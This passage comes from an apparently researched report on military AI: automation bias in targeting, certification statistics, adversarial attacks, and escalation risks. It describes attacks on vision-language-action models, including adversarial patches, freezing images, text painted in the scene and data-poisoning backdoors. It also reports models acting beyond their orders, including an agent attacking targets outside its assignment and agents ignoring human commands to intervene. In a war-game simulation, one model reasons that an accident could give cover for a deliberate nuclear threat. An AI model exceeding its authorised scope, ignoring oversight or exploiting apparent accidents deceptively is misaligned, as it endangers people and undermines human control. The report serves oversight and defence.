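Future officers did much better in a different task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of about the same age in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, with all the features visible, the estimated chance of switching to an AI's wrong answer was 8.3 percent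 for cadets and 18.2 percent for the others. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

The cadets may simply have been better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the others got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference. But their estimates seem to cover every round with wrong advice, including those in which a participant had already made the same mistake and had no right answer to abandon. Cadets who started with the right answer probably abandoned it more often than the estimates suggest, perhaps 11 percent of the time if cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice.

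The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. The number of trials suggests that the 45 percent figure includes people who had already answered correctly, so it probably overstates how much the groups distrusted the AI.

People seem to resist bad advice when they have good evidence of their own, which may explain why the two studies' results differ. Holbrook's participants could not check the robot's claim, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reported an earlier version of the aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults. In most conditions, people who had done well in practice were also less likely to change their answers.

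People may resist some kinds of machine advice more than others. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military moral decisions, found that participants often distrusted a robot's ethical judgement, and none mentioned following it blindly. An officer might therefore accept too readily a system's claim that an object is a tank, while still thinking for himself about whether to destroy it. If the object is really an ambulance, he would be basing that decision on a false premise.

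None of these experiments reproduces a long shift with a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. An improved detector could make fewer mistakes while its operators catch a smaller share of them. The aircraft experiment also could not test what happens when the software gives no warning. An operator who sees only the model's alarms has no chance to notice a family that the model missed beside the tank.

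### Fifteen seconds for each request

An operator who receives 40 requests in ten minutes has 15 seconds for each. That is a little longer than the cadets had to compare three features of an aircraft, but the operator also has to check the surroundings and the map. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, the operator can deal with only 13 of the 40 requests. The army then has to add operators, use fewer drones, let requests expire or accept hasty approvals. Requests can also arrive faster than the average, because drones that reach a convoy together may send ten in a minute, or one every six seconds.

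False alarms also take up this time. In the example with 10 tanks, two-thirds of the operator's attention would go to vehicles that are not tanks.

Repetition makes the problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who stop paying close attention after approving many requests in a row. Those users mostly approve software tasks. The stakes of a strike may keep a soldier more alert, but he also contends with fear and lack of sleep.

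Reports of hasty approvals in war are disputed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of officers who spent as little as twenty seconds on an AI-generated target before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of such decisions with Lavender, an Israeli system for finding suspected combatants, were "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders set that level. Both works rely on other people's reporting.

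The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to examine it, the authority to step in and a way to change the outcome.

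A message that reads "tank, 94 percent" gives an operator little to check before approving a strike, and the percentage may mislead him. If the developers calibrated the model on pictures in which half the vehicles were tanks, the percentage will be far too high in an area where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank. The operator needs the picture, the time it was taken, a wider view that shows who is nearby, and a way to request another look. He should also know how often the system has been wrong in similar terrain and which friendly units are in the area.

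Authority means the operator can refuse without justifying every refusal to an impatient superior. His decision can change what happens only if the link still works when he makes it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Thinking first would be only a partial remedy, because participants in both main experiments committed to an answer before the advice came, and some still changed it. An operator whose screen shows the word "tank" from the start may find it even harder to disagree.

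### Whether machines would kill fewer bystanders

Otis makes a serious argument that the alternative to Scout AI's tank-hunting drones might be artillery, which is less precise. Unguided shells often land tens of metres from where gunners aim, so they fire many, and the shells cannot turn away if a school bus arrives. A drone can fly up to one tank with a small charge and abort the attack at the last moment.

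Adams adds that an autonomous weapon is unlikely to fire out of fear, as an eighteen-year-old soldier might. A soldier who waits to be sure may be killed, but a drone's owners risk only the drone, so they can have it fly closer and look again. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Machines also don't act out of anger or revenge. In Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), the philosopher Erich Riesen accepts that autonomous weapons make mistakes but says they operate by rules they cannot disobey.

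The comparison with artillery combines two kinds of precision, hitting the chosen target and choosing the right one. Guidance provides the first even when a human chooses the target, so the comparison supports using guided drones much more than it supports letting drones choose targets. It is strongest when jamming has cut the link to the operator and the only alternatives are shelling the area or letting the tanks go. Even then, drones that attacked on every alarm in the example would destroy about 20 other vehicles. Shelling might do more or less harm, depending on the number of shells and who lives in the area.

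A machine feels no fear, which is an advantage, but it also has no reluctance to kill. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse their judgement when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. Human anger can still affect a machine through its settings. If a furious commander lowers the score at which drones may attack, every drone under his command can immediately attack on weaker evidence.

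Riesen's point holds for rules written in ordinary code, such as a boundary or a time limit. It doesn't extend to a rule to attack only tanks, because a general model can follow that rule and still hit a harvester that it has mistaken for a tank.

Lieutenant Colonel Nick Rinaldi, who supervises Scout AI's work for the Army Applications Laboratory, is more cautious than the company. He told TechCrunch that automated targeting is hard and unlikely to be used outside constrained environments in the near term, though he thinks it is worth investigating whether VLAs could reason about threats. The risk of false alarms supports his caution. In a constrained environment, such as a closed stretch of front where most vehicles are enemy armour and civilians have left, most alarms would be right, and a wrong one would be less likely to kill a bystander.

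## Errors, attacks on the model and the limits of testing

Even in a constrained environment, an army needs to know how often a model will fail. Certification is the formal judgement that a system meets its requirements and is reliable enough to issue to troops. Testers have long certified narrow software, but a general model lacks much of what that work depends on, including a complete list of requirements.

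### What testers would have to check

The requirements for a route-following program might fit on a few pages. One might be that the drone flies home when its battery falls to 20 percent, which a tester can check by running the battery down in wind, cold and darkness. An army that buys a general model wants something closer to "do what the officer means, within the law". A tester can't determine from that requirement what counts as a failure when the officer's order mentions one blue truck and the drone finds two.

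There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. If an order has eight parts, such as the action, the object and the deadline, and each part has ten possible values, there are 100 million possible orders. Testing them at one per second would take more than three years, and that would not cover the different weather, light and traffic in which each order might be carried out.

Small changes in phrasing can change how a language model interprets an order, so a model that passes a test on "hold fire if civilians are near" may still fail on "don't shoot if there are people about". Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect when they tested 22 language models in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Meta's Llama models seemed safe when the testers made harmful requests directly, but attacks succeeded several times as often when the testers disguised the requests, and sometimes the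 increase was far larger.

Updates are also hard to test. Engineers who change conventional software can see which lines they changed and retest the functions that depend on them. Further training can alter any of a model's parameters, so an update that improves driving in snow might also change how the truck responds to an order to stop. Tong and colleagues found that newer versions of a model were not always safer. A newer Gemini Flash model resisted attacks better than its predecessor, but a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning was more vulnerable than the original on several measures. Although the study tested language models rather than vehicles, its results are a good reason to retest after every update. DARPA says it can adapt its RACER driving software to new terrain in a day, but a full set of tests would take much longer.

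### How many trials are enough

If a system fails on a fraction p of its missions, the chance that it completes n missions in a row without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that the missions are independent. After n successes, testers can calculate a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. It is the value of p at which such a run of luck would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

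Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is a modest requirement, since a fleet of a thousand vehicles that each carried out ten tasks a day would still have about one failure a day. Showing that the rate is below that takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would last 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous testing, though fifty vehicles working in parallel could finish in just over four days. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the testers need about 47,000 trials. If the developers retrain the model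 to fix the fault, they have a new version, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. A truck could pass all 30,000 trials on dry tracks but always get stuck in deep snow. If one wartime mission in 100 takes place in deep snow, the truck's real failure rate is at least 1 percent, a hundred times the bound. This is distribution shift again, and more trials on dry tracks would not reveal it. Simulation makes 30,000 trials practical, but the bound then applies only to performance in the simulator. Testers also cannot drive one loop 30,000 times and count each lap as an independent trial.

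Supporters of general models can fairly object to demanding perfection from a machine, since no soldier passes 30,000 trials before going to war. A model should be compared with whatever the army would use instead. Conventional software needs fewer trials because engineers can also read the code and trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. They have much less to read in a trained network, so more of the evidence has to come from trials. Copies of a model can also all make the same mistake at the same moment, which a thousand soldiers seldom do.

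### One flaw in a thousand vehicles

Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten fail each day, and a day with more than 25 failures would be extremely rare. An army can plan for these failures by keeping spares.

Now suppose all 1,000 vehicles run the same model, which fails whenever the sun is low over fresh snow, and that this happens on one day in 100. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 vehicles now fail on the same day. Statisticians call such failures correlated. Spare vehicles don't help because they run the same model. If the flaw makes the model mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles, it could cause hundreds of wrong strikes before anyone understands why.

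Sharing a model also has advantages. A flaw that affects every vehicle tends to be found sooner than one that affects a few, and a single update can repair the whole fleet. The update could also introduce a new flaw across the fleet, so a careful army would install it on a few vehicles first. Using two different models would further reduce the risk of a flaw affecting every vehicle, but it would roughly double the testing, and two models built from the same base model might still share flaws.

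An enemy has a strong incentive to look for shared flaws. If he captures one drone and finds a way to mislead it, the same trick may work on all the others.

### Manipulated images, orders and training data

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model fail. Researchers have tried such attacks on several VLAs, mostly ones that control robot arms.

Some attacks change the scene in front of the camera. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a single specially patterned object in the robot's field of view, in simulation and with real robots. Average success rates fell by 31 to 40 percent for the two VLAs they tested, including Physical Intelligence's π0. In complex scenes the robots almost never succeeded. The attack needs no access to the robot's software, which matters in war because the enemy controls much of what a vehicle's cameras see.

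In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed printed patterns to attack a model without knowing its architecture. The patterns raised failure rates substantially, though only in simulation. If such patterns work on real vehicles, keeping a model's design secret will protect it less than its owners might hope. The researchers also developed a defence that removed much of the effect.

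Other attacks alter the image itself. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used manipulated images to make three VLAs stop acting and ignore later instructions. The attacks succeeded 76.2 percent of the time on average, and a single image could work against many different instructions. Freezing is mostly a nuisance in a robot arm, but it would make a truck on a road under fire an easier target, and a drone that ignores new instructions may also ignore an order to turn back. However, an enemy would need access to the vehicle's video to alter the image instead of the scene.

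Manipulating images and text together is also effective. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), leading vision-language-action models (VLAs) failed more than 60 percent of the time under such attacks. That figure is hard to translate into a risk for vehicles, since many VLAs often fail without any interference.

Testers could easily miss two problems involving text. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes models that refuse in words while still giving a high probability to the dangerous movement. A tester who read only the words would record a pass. The survey also describes experiments in which researchers misled robots with signs and printed text in the workspace, because VLAs struggle to separate their user's instructions from other writing they see. An enemy without access to the operator's keyboard may therefore be able to mislead a system by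 painting a sentence on a wall.

Someone who can tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. According to Li and colleagues, corrupting a small fraction of the recordings is enough, and the model performs normally without the trigger. The trigger can be an ordinary object or even the robot's starting position, which leaves nothing unusual to see. A model with a backdoor could pass 30,000 trials without a failure if none of them included the trigger. Military developers who buy recordings from outside suppliers, or pay another company to adapt their model, have to trust those companies.

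These results show that VLAs are vulnerable in laboratories, but not how easily an enemy could exploit them. Li and colleagues note that most published attacks and defences used the same model, OpenVLA, which anyone can study because it is open-weight. DARPA's *SABER* page, which describes a programme to test such attacks, states that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings and that the risks there "remain largely unknown". A pattern that works on a clean table two metres from a fixed camera may fail when it is muddy, half a kilometre away and in view for a second. But an enemy would have years to practise, captured vehicles to test on, and more to gain than academic researchers. An enemy may also find simpler methods, like the Marines who got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

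### Commercial models as a security weakness

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that any use of commercial foundation models gives an enemy new ways to attack a military system. They write mainly about intelligence and targeting, but the argument applies equally to a vehicle built on a commercial base model.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that commercial models cannot provide the traceability that military and safety-critical systems normally require, because no one can account for all the data and labour that went into them. Traceability means a record of every component and where it came from. Developers train commercial models on enormous amounts of material from the internet, where an attacker can plant corrupted examples. They also employ many people to label data and score a model's answers, and any of these workers could corrupt the model, deliberately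 or by accident.

Khlaaf and colleagues say that if a defence company tried to fix the problem by training the model further on its own data, attackers could still bypass that training and any added safeguards, because researchers have repeatedly found attacks that transfer from one model to another. They say that armed forces may need to separate their models from commercial ones, and quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

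The best-supported reply is DARPA's point that attacks of this kind remain unproven in the field. Another is that a model on a closed military network is harder to attack than a public chatbot, because outsiders cannot send it thousands of trial questions. Commercial models also vary greatly in vulnerability. When Tong and colleagues tried five methods of getting round safeguards, Anthropic's Claude models resisted well, and in some tests the attacks succeeded less often than direct requests. These results may not hold for methods the researchers did not try.

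Separate military models would not solve every problem either. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that such models would still make mistakes and that an enemy could still extract data by observing their outputs. An army would also have far less training data, and the experiments on adapting VLAs suggest that broad pretraining matters a lot. A purely military model might therefore be easier to trace but worse at driving.

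The argument is strongest for open-weight base models. An enemy can download the same base model, search it for weaknesses at leisure and then try to exploit them in the military version. Further training may remove some, but the defence company can't know in advance which ones.

### Models that go beyond their orders

A system can also cause harm without an enemy attack, by doing more than its operator asked. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's model, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

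The 29.2 percent figure does not apply directly to military vehicles. The agents in that test worked on computer networks, where they could choose among many tools and plan many steps ahead. A small model that outputs only steering and throttle has far fewer ways to exceed its orders. An orchestrator is more like those agents because it makes plans and sends commands to other software. In military systems too, a limit written into an instruction may not hold. Tong and colleagues found that some language models, when working as agents, fixed on their goal and disregarded human commands to intervene. An army that tells an orchestrator in plain language to keep its drones west of the river should therefore have another way to keep them there.

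### Checks in ordinary code

Supporters of general models argue that testers need not certify everything a model might do if deterministic checks, written in ordinary code, block its dangerous outputs.

One type of check corrects unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. Engineers define a set of safe actions, and the software replaces any unsafe action *u* from the model with the closest safe action *a*, found by minimising ‖a − u‖². If the model outputs a speed of 12 metres a second where the limit is 8, the check reduces the speed to 8 and leaves the steering unchanged, as long as that combination is safe. The calculation is fast enough to repeat at every step.

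Checks of this kind make testing much easier. Say a model tries to leave its permitted area on one mission in 100, and the boundary check fails on one mission in 10,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the drone leaves the area on one mission in a million. Testers could never demonstrate that figure by flying missions, but they can examine the boundary check by itself, because engineers can specify exactly what it should do. The failures are no longer unrelated if the enemy sends false satellite signals and both the model and the check rely on them. The drone can then cross the boundary while its software registers a position well inside it.

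The checks also have drawbacks. Li and colleagues report that cautious checks block some valid actions, so the robot completes fewer tasks. Repeated corrections can also push the robot into situations unlike its training data, where the model is more likely to make another mistake. A slow check can delay the robot's response enough to cause a collision.

Their greatest limitation is that they work on geometry, so they cannot enforce a rule like "do not block the ambulance" by themselves. Li and colleagues describe RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate such rules into formal logic. This approach covers more rules but takes longer, and if the language model mistranslates a rule, the software will enforce the wrong one.

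Ordinary code can limit the number of strikes as well as the area and duration of an attack, which is particularly useful against correlated failure. If the software released only ten of 1,000 single-use attack drones until an officer had reviewed the results, a shared flaw could cause at most ten wrong strikes before someone could notice it. An army that wanted to overwhelm an enemy with hundreds of drones at once would have to give up that protection. The code that enforces these limits also cannot determine whether the ten drones hit the right targets. Such checks can therefore largely bound where and how often a vehicle does harm, but they leave target identification about as hard to certify as before.

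### Who tests for the Pentagon

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who doubts that anyone can easily verify these models, has also warned against treating demonstrations as fielded capability. In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is partly responsible for telling the two apart. Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers lacked an independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions. The armed services have their own test teams, but by law no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

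In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Counts of the earlier staff range from 82 civilians in post to 126 authorised positions. The order also ended the office's contracts with outside analysts. By September 2025, the number of civilian positions had risen to 45.

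*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Some of the remaining staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staff also pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. These gaps matter because the office may have to assess drones designed to work without a radio link.

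The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the drop was harmless, because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled the programme. A bigger concern for new technology is the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that skips some traditional steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active programmes on that route, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid required tests. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught, so the evidence shows a higher risk but not yet any harm.

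GAO has separately recommended that the Pentagon require test plans that developers and testers keep revising as a system changes, which would suit models that are updated often. The Pentagon fully accepted 7 of the GAO report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted 5 and rejected 1.

SABER is one of two DARPA research programmes that address weaknesses in the tests themselves. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan to spend nine months on ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says that people have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. In May 2026 one contractor,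 Kitware (2026), announced a two-year SABER contract that includes field tests, so results may not arrive until 2028.

Those results may also be of little use for assessing VLAs. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already working on red teams for language and foundation models but neglecting "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems, and he presented SABER as filling that gap. The weakened test office, one of the programme's partners, will need enough specialists to use what the red team learns.

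The other programme, ASIMOV, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous weapon is ready to handle it. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, says, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for the programme, and the contractors are developing simulated environments in which they can vary a scenario and make it progressively harder. For example, a tester might start with a tank in an empty field, then add a road, a bus and a soldier who may be surrendering. This could help with the missing specification, because people would have to agree on the right behaviour in each case.

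Academic researchers are working on a simpler version for language models. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARMOR 2025* that existing safety tests cover general social risks but not the legal and ethical rules of military operations. A model could therefore do very well on those tests without being tested on when a wounded soldier is protected. A text-based test of those rules would still not show that the model can recognise a wounded soldier through a drone's camera.

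The Pentagon's office for responsible AI has had trouble finding people for such work. By February 2026 it had filled 3 of its 10 posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which reports another GAO study. Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished. A council where different parts of the Pentagon share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI.

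Outsiders are now less able to judge the results. In 2026 the operational test office removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been there for years, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports online. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Two members of Congress have demanded answers from Hegseth, and other critics see the removal as part of a wider effort to avoid oversight. The official's concern has some merit for vehicles that share a model, since one published flaw could help an enemy against all of them. It is a weaker reason for removing the older reports, which any foreign government could have copied while they were public.

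## How these systems could start or widen a conflict

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict starts or grows without either side intending it. Suppose two rival navies patrol a disputed strait with armed unmanned boats, and neither government wants a war. A boat might open fire before anyone ashore can stop it. The two fleets might keep reacting to each other's moves, or the software might mistake a fishing vessel for an attacker. The governments might also take greater risks because the boats have no crews, and the orchestrator that plans the boats' actions might tend to choose force. These causes can combine, but each needs its own remedy, and researchers have tested only some of them.

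### Shots before anyone can intervene

One of the boats detects a small craft two kilometres away, heading straight for it at 20 metres a second. The boat's rules of engagement let it fire on any vessel that comes within 500 metres on such a course, and the craft will reach that distance in 75 seconds. That is enough time for an officer ashore who is already watching the video to cancel the shot, but not for someone to find and brief a defence minister. By the time the minister hears about the first shot, the other navy's boats may have returned fire.

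In effect, whoever wrote the 500-metre rule made the decision, perhaps months earlier and with a different situation in mind. Close-in weapon systems on warships already work this way, but they mostly shoot at missiles, which carry no crew, while a boat that shoots at other vessels can kill the people aboard.

Requiring a human decision between detection and firing breaks this chain. If the officer has not answered by the time the craft reaches 500 metres, the boat holds fire and turns away. The navy may lose the boat if the craft is full of explosives, but it loses no sailors. An unmanned boat can therefore risk waiting longer than a crewed one, unless it is guarding a ship with 300 people on board.

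A military that waits for human approval before firing is at a disadvantage if its opponent does not. If one navy's boats fire after two seconds and the other's need 30 seconds for approval, the slower navy will lose more boats, and its admirals will want to drop the approval step. Scholars have warned about this pressure for years. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites arguments that machine speed could outpace human deliberation and that shorter decision times could undermine nuclear deterrence. It also notes that these scholars had to theorise about how AI systems would reason in a crisis, without data on the systems' actual decisions.

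### Two automated systems that respond to each other

Suppose navy A's software sends 1.5 boats for every boat it faces, to be sure of winning. Its engineers test the software in a simulator against an opponent who sends one boat for every two. In each round, both sides respond once and the number of boats is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the confrontation dies down. But navy B's real software also sends 1.5 boats for every boat it faces, so the number is multiplied by 2.25 instead. If each response takes a minute, two boats become about 115 (2 × 2.25⁵) after five rounds, or ten minutes.

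Both programs are following rules that their owners tested and approved, so neither has malfunctioned. But the navies could not test the two together, because each keeps its software secret. A general model makes the interaction harder to foresee, because its response may depend on the wording of an order or on what the cameras show, and even its owner could not reduce that response to a number like 1.5.

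Financial markets provide a real example of automated systems reacting to one another at high speed. As US share prices plunged on 6 May 2010, fast trading programs exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, largely with one another, according to a report by US regulators. Their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. No one has the power to impose a similar pause on two navies facing each other in a strait.

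One navy can still interrupt the cycle by itself. If A's code releases at most ten boats without an officer's approval, B's software sends 15 in response, and the growth stops there unless the officer approves more. A may then be outnumbered for a few minutes. Speed can also help to end a confrontation, since two systems that both respond with fewer boats than they face would back down sooner than two nervous captains.

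### Errors that look like attacks

If an unmanned boat misidentifies a patrol vessel and sinks it, the other government knows that its sailors are dead but not why. The boat's owners may not know either until engineers have gone through the logs, which could take days. If the owners call it an accident, the other government can't take that as proof, because they would say the same after a deliberate attack. Meanwhile, it has to decide whether to wait for an explanation or strike before it loses more ships.

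Even a very low error rate adds up over many encounters. Suppose each encounter between a boat and another vessel carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistaken shot. Over 10,000 independent encounters, the chance of at least one mistaken shot is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5 percent. A hundred boats that each met one vessel a day would reach 10,000 encounters in 100 days.

If a person had to approve each shot and stopped nine out of ten mistaken ones, the rate would fall to 1 in a million:

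| Encounters | Chance of at least one mistaken shot | With a person who stops nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A hurried officer who stopped only half of the mistaken shots would reduce the 9.5 percent chance to 4.9 percent. The error rate of 1 in 100,000 is hypothetical, and demonstrating a rate that low would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. A mistaken shot may also not lead to further fighting. If one in 20 did, the chance of further fighting over 10,000 encounters would be about 0.5 percent with no human approving the shots.

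The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely if all the boats run the same model. On average, 10,000 encounters produce 0.1 mistaken shots. If mistakes always came 20 at a time and the average stayed the same, the chance of any mistaken shots would fall to about 0.5 percent, but the other side would be unlikely to believe that 20 boats had fired by accident.

The best-known case of a person stopping such a chain is from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, a consideration outside the sensor data. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning. People can also make things worse. According to the US Navy's investigation, the *Vincennes*'s system correctly recorded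 a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian code, but the crew took it for a descending fighter.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to this kind of accident. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where a carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. The teams first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Finally, the teams planned a response to China's reaction, which was aggressive in some games and restrained in others.

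Of the teams that had chosen aggressive actions before the misfire, 94 percent chose them again afterwards. Of the teams that had started with de-escalatory actions, 65 percent also chose aggressive ones after the misfire. Neither the weapon's stated accuracy, which varied between teams, nor the crew's training made a significant difference to the teams' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the result gives little reason to expect officials to tighten their rules when a weapon is less reliable.

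All the human teams played the side whose weapon had misfired, and they knew it had not worked as intended. The experiment therefore shows how the owners of a faulty weapon might behave, but not whether the victims would mistake the error for a deliberate attack.

Payne's simulation comes closer to testing that, although with AI models instead of people. He had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more severe one. The program told the model that had made the choice that this was an accident, but showed its opponent only the action. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

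Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in Payne's games. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out war. These accidents show how far the outcome can exceed what a player intended, but both came on the last turn, so the games don't show how the opponent would have interpreted them. Some models also treated their own accidents as useful. Claude reasoned that an earlier accident, which its opponent believed was deliberate, might give cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. If leaders reasoned the same way, honest claims of an accident would be harder to believe.

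### When no crew is at risk

A government that would hesitate to send sailors close to a hostile coast may send an unmanned boat, and the other government may be more willing to shoot at it because nobody will die. This would lead to more incidents, each requiring a response. But the incidents may be less dangerous, because losing a boat is easier to accept than losing a crew.

The best example of such restraint is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large unmanned surveillance aircraft that cost more than $100 million. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iran but called them off shortly before they were due. He said he had learned that about 150 people would probably die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also said it would have made a big difference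 if someone had been on board.

Half a year later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iran-backed militia and bombed it, then killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani a week after the rocket attack. The two cases also differed in other ways, including an attack on the US embassy in Baghdad before Soleimani was killed, so the comparison is imperfect. But it is consistent with the view that governments react more strongly to a death than to the loss of an expensive machine.

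The shootdown also supports the opposite worry, that using unmanned aircraft can make a crisis more likely. An Iranian commander said his forces had tracked a nearby American aircraft with 35 people on board and had chosen not to fire at it. If that is true, a crew on the Global Hawk might have kept them from firing and prevented the crisis. The United States also came close to killing about 150 people in retaliation for the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The president had time to change his mind because the decision to retaliate was his and no machine had already acted on it.

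The overall effect of removing crews depends on how much more frequent incidents would become and how much less likely each would be to lead to fighting. Nobody has measured either. If incidents became five times as frequent but each was only a tenth as likely to lead to fighting, the total risk would halve. If they became 20 times as frequent, with the same drop in likelihood, it would double. The likelihood of fighting also depends on whether the target has a crew. An unmanned boat that sinks a crewed patrol vessel kills people instead of just costing the other side money, and their government will not care much that the attacker had no crew.

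### Models that favour force

Human approval helps less when a model's tendencies have already shaped the options. For example, an officer might ask an orchestrator model what to do about a rival's boats near a cable-laying ship. The model suggests ramming them, firing warning shots or surrounding them. The officer approves the mildest option, the rival's boats respond, and the incident escalates. A human made the decision, but the model had left out the option of withdrawing the ship for an hour.

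Researchers have tested whether language models have such preferences by having them play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started much of this work, but its models are so old that it is now mainly of historical interest. Each simulation had eight fictional nations, all run by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. The study ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three scenarios.

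All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant reduction over the two weeks. The average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario, in which no attack had taken place beforehand. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict this. Violent actions were still rare, except with one model:

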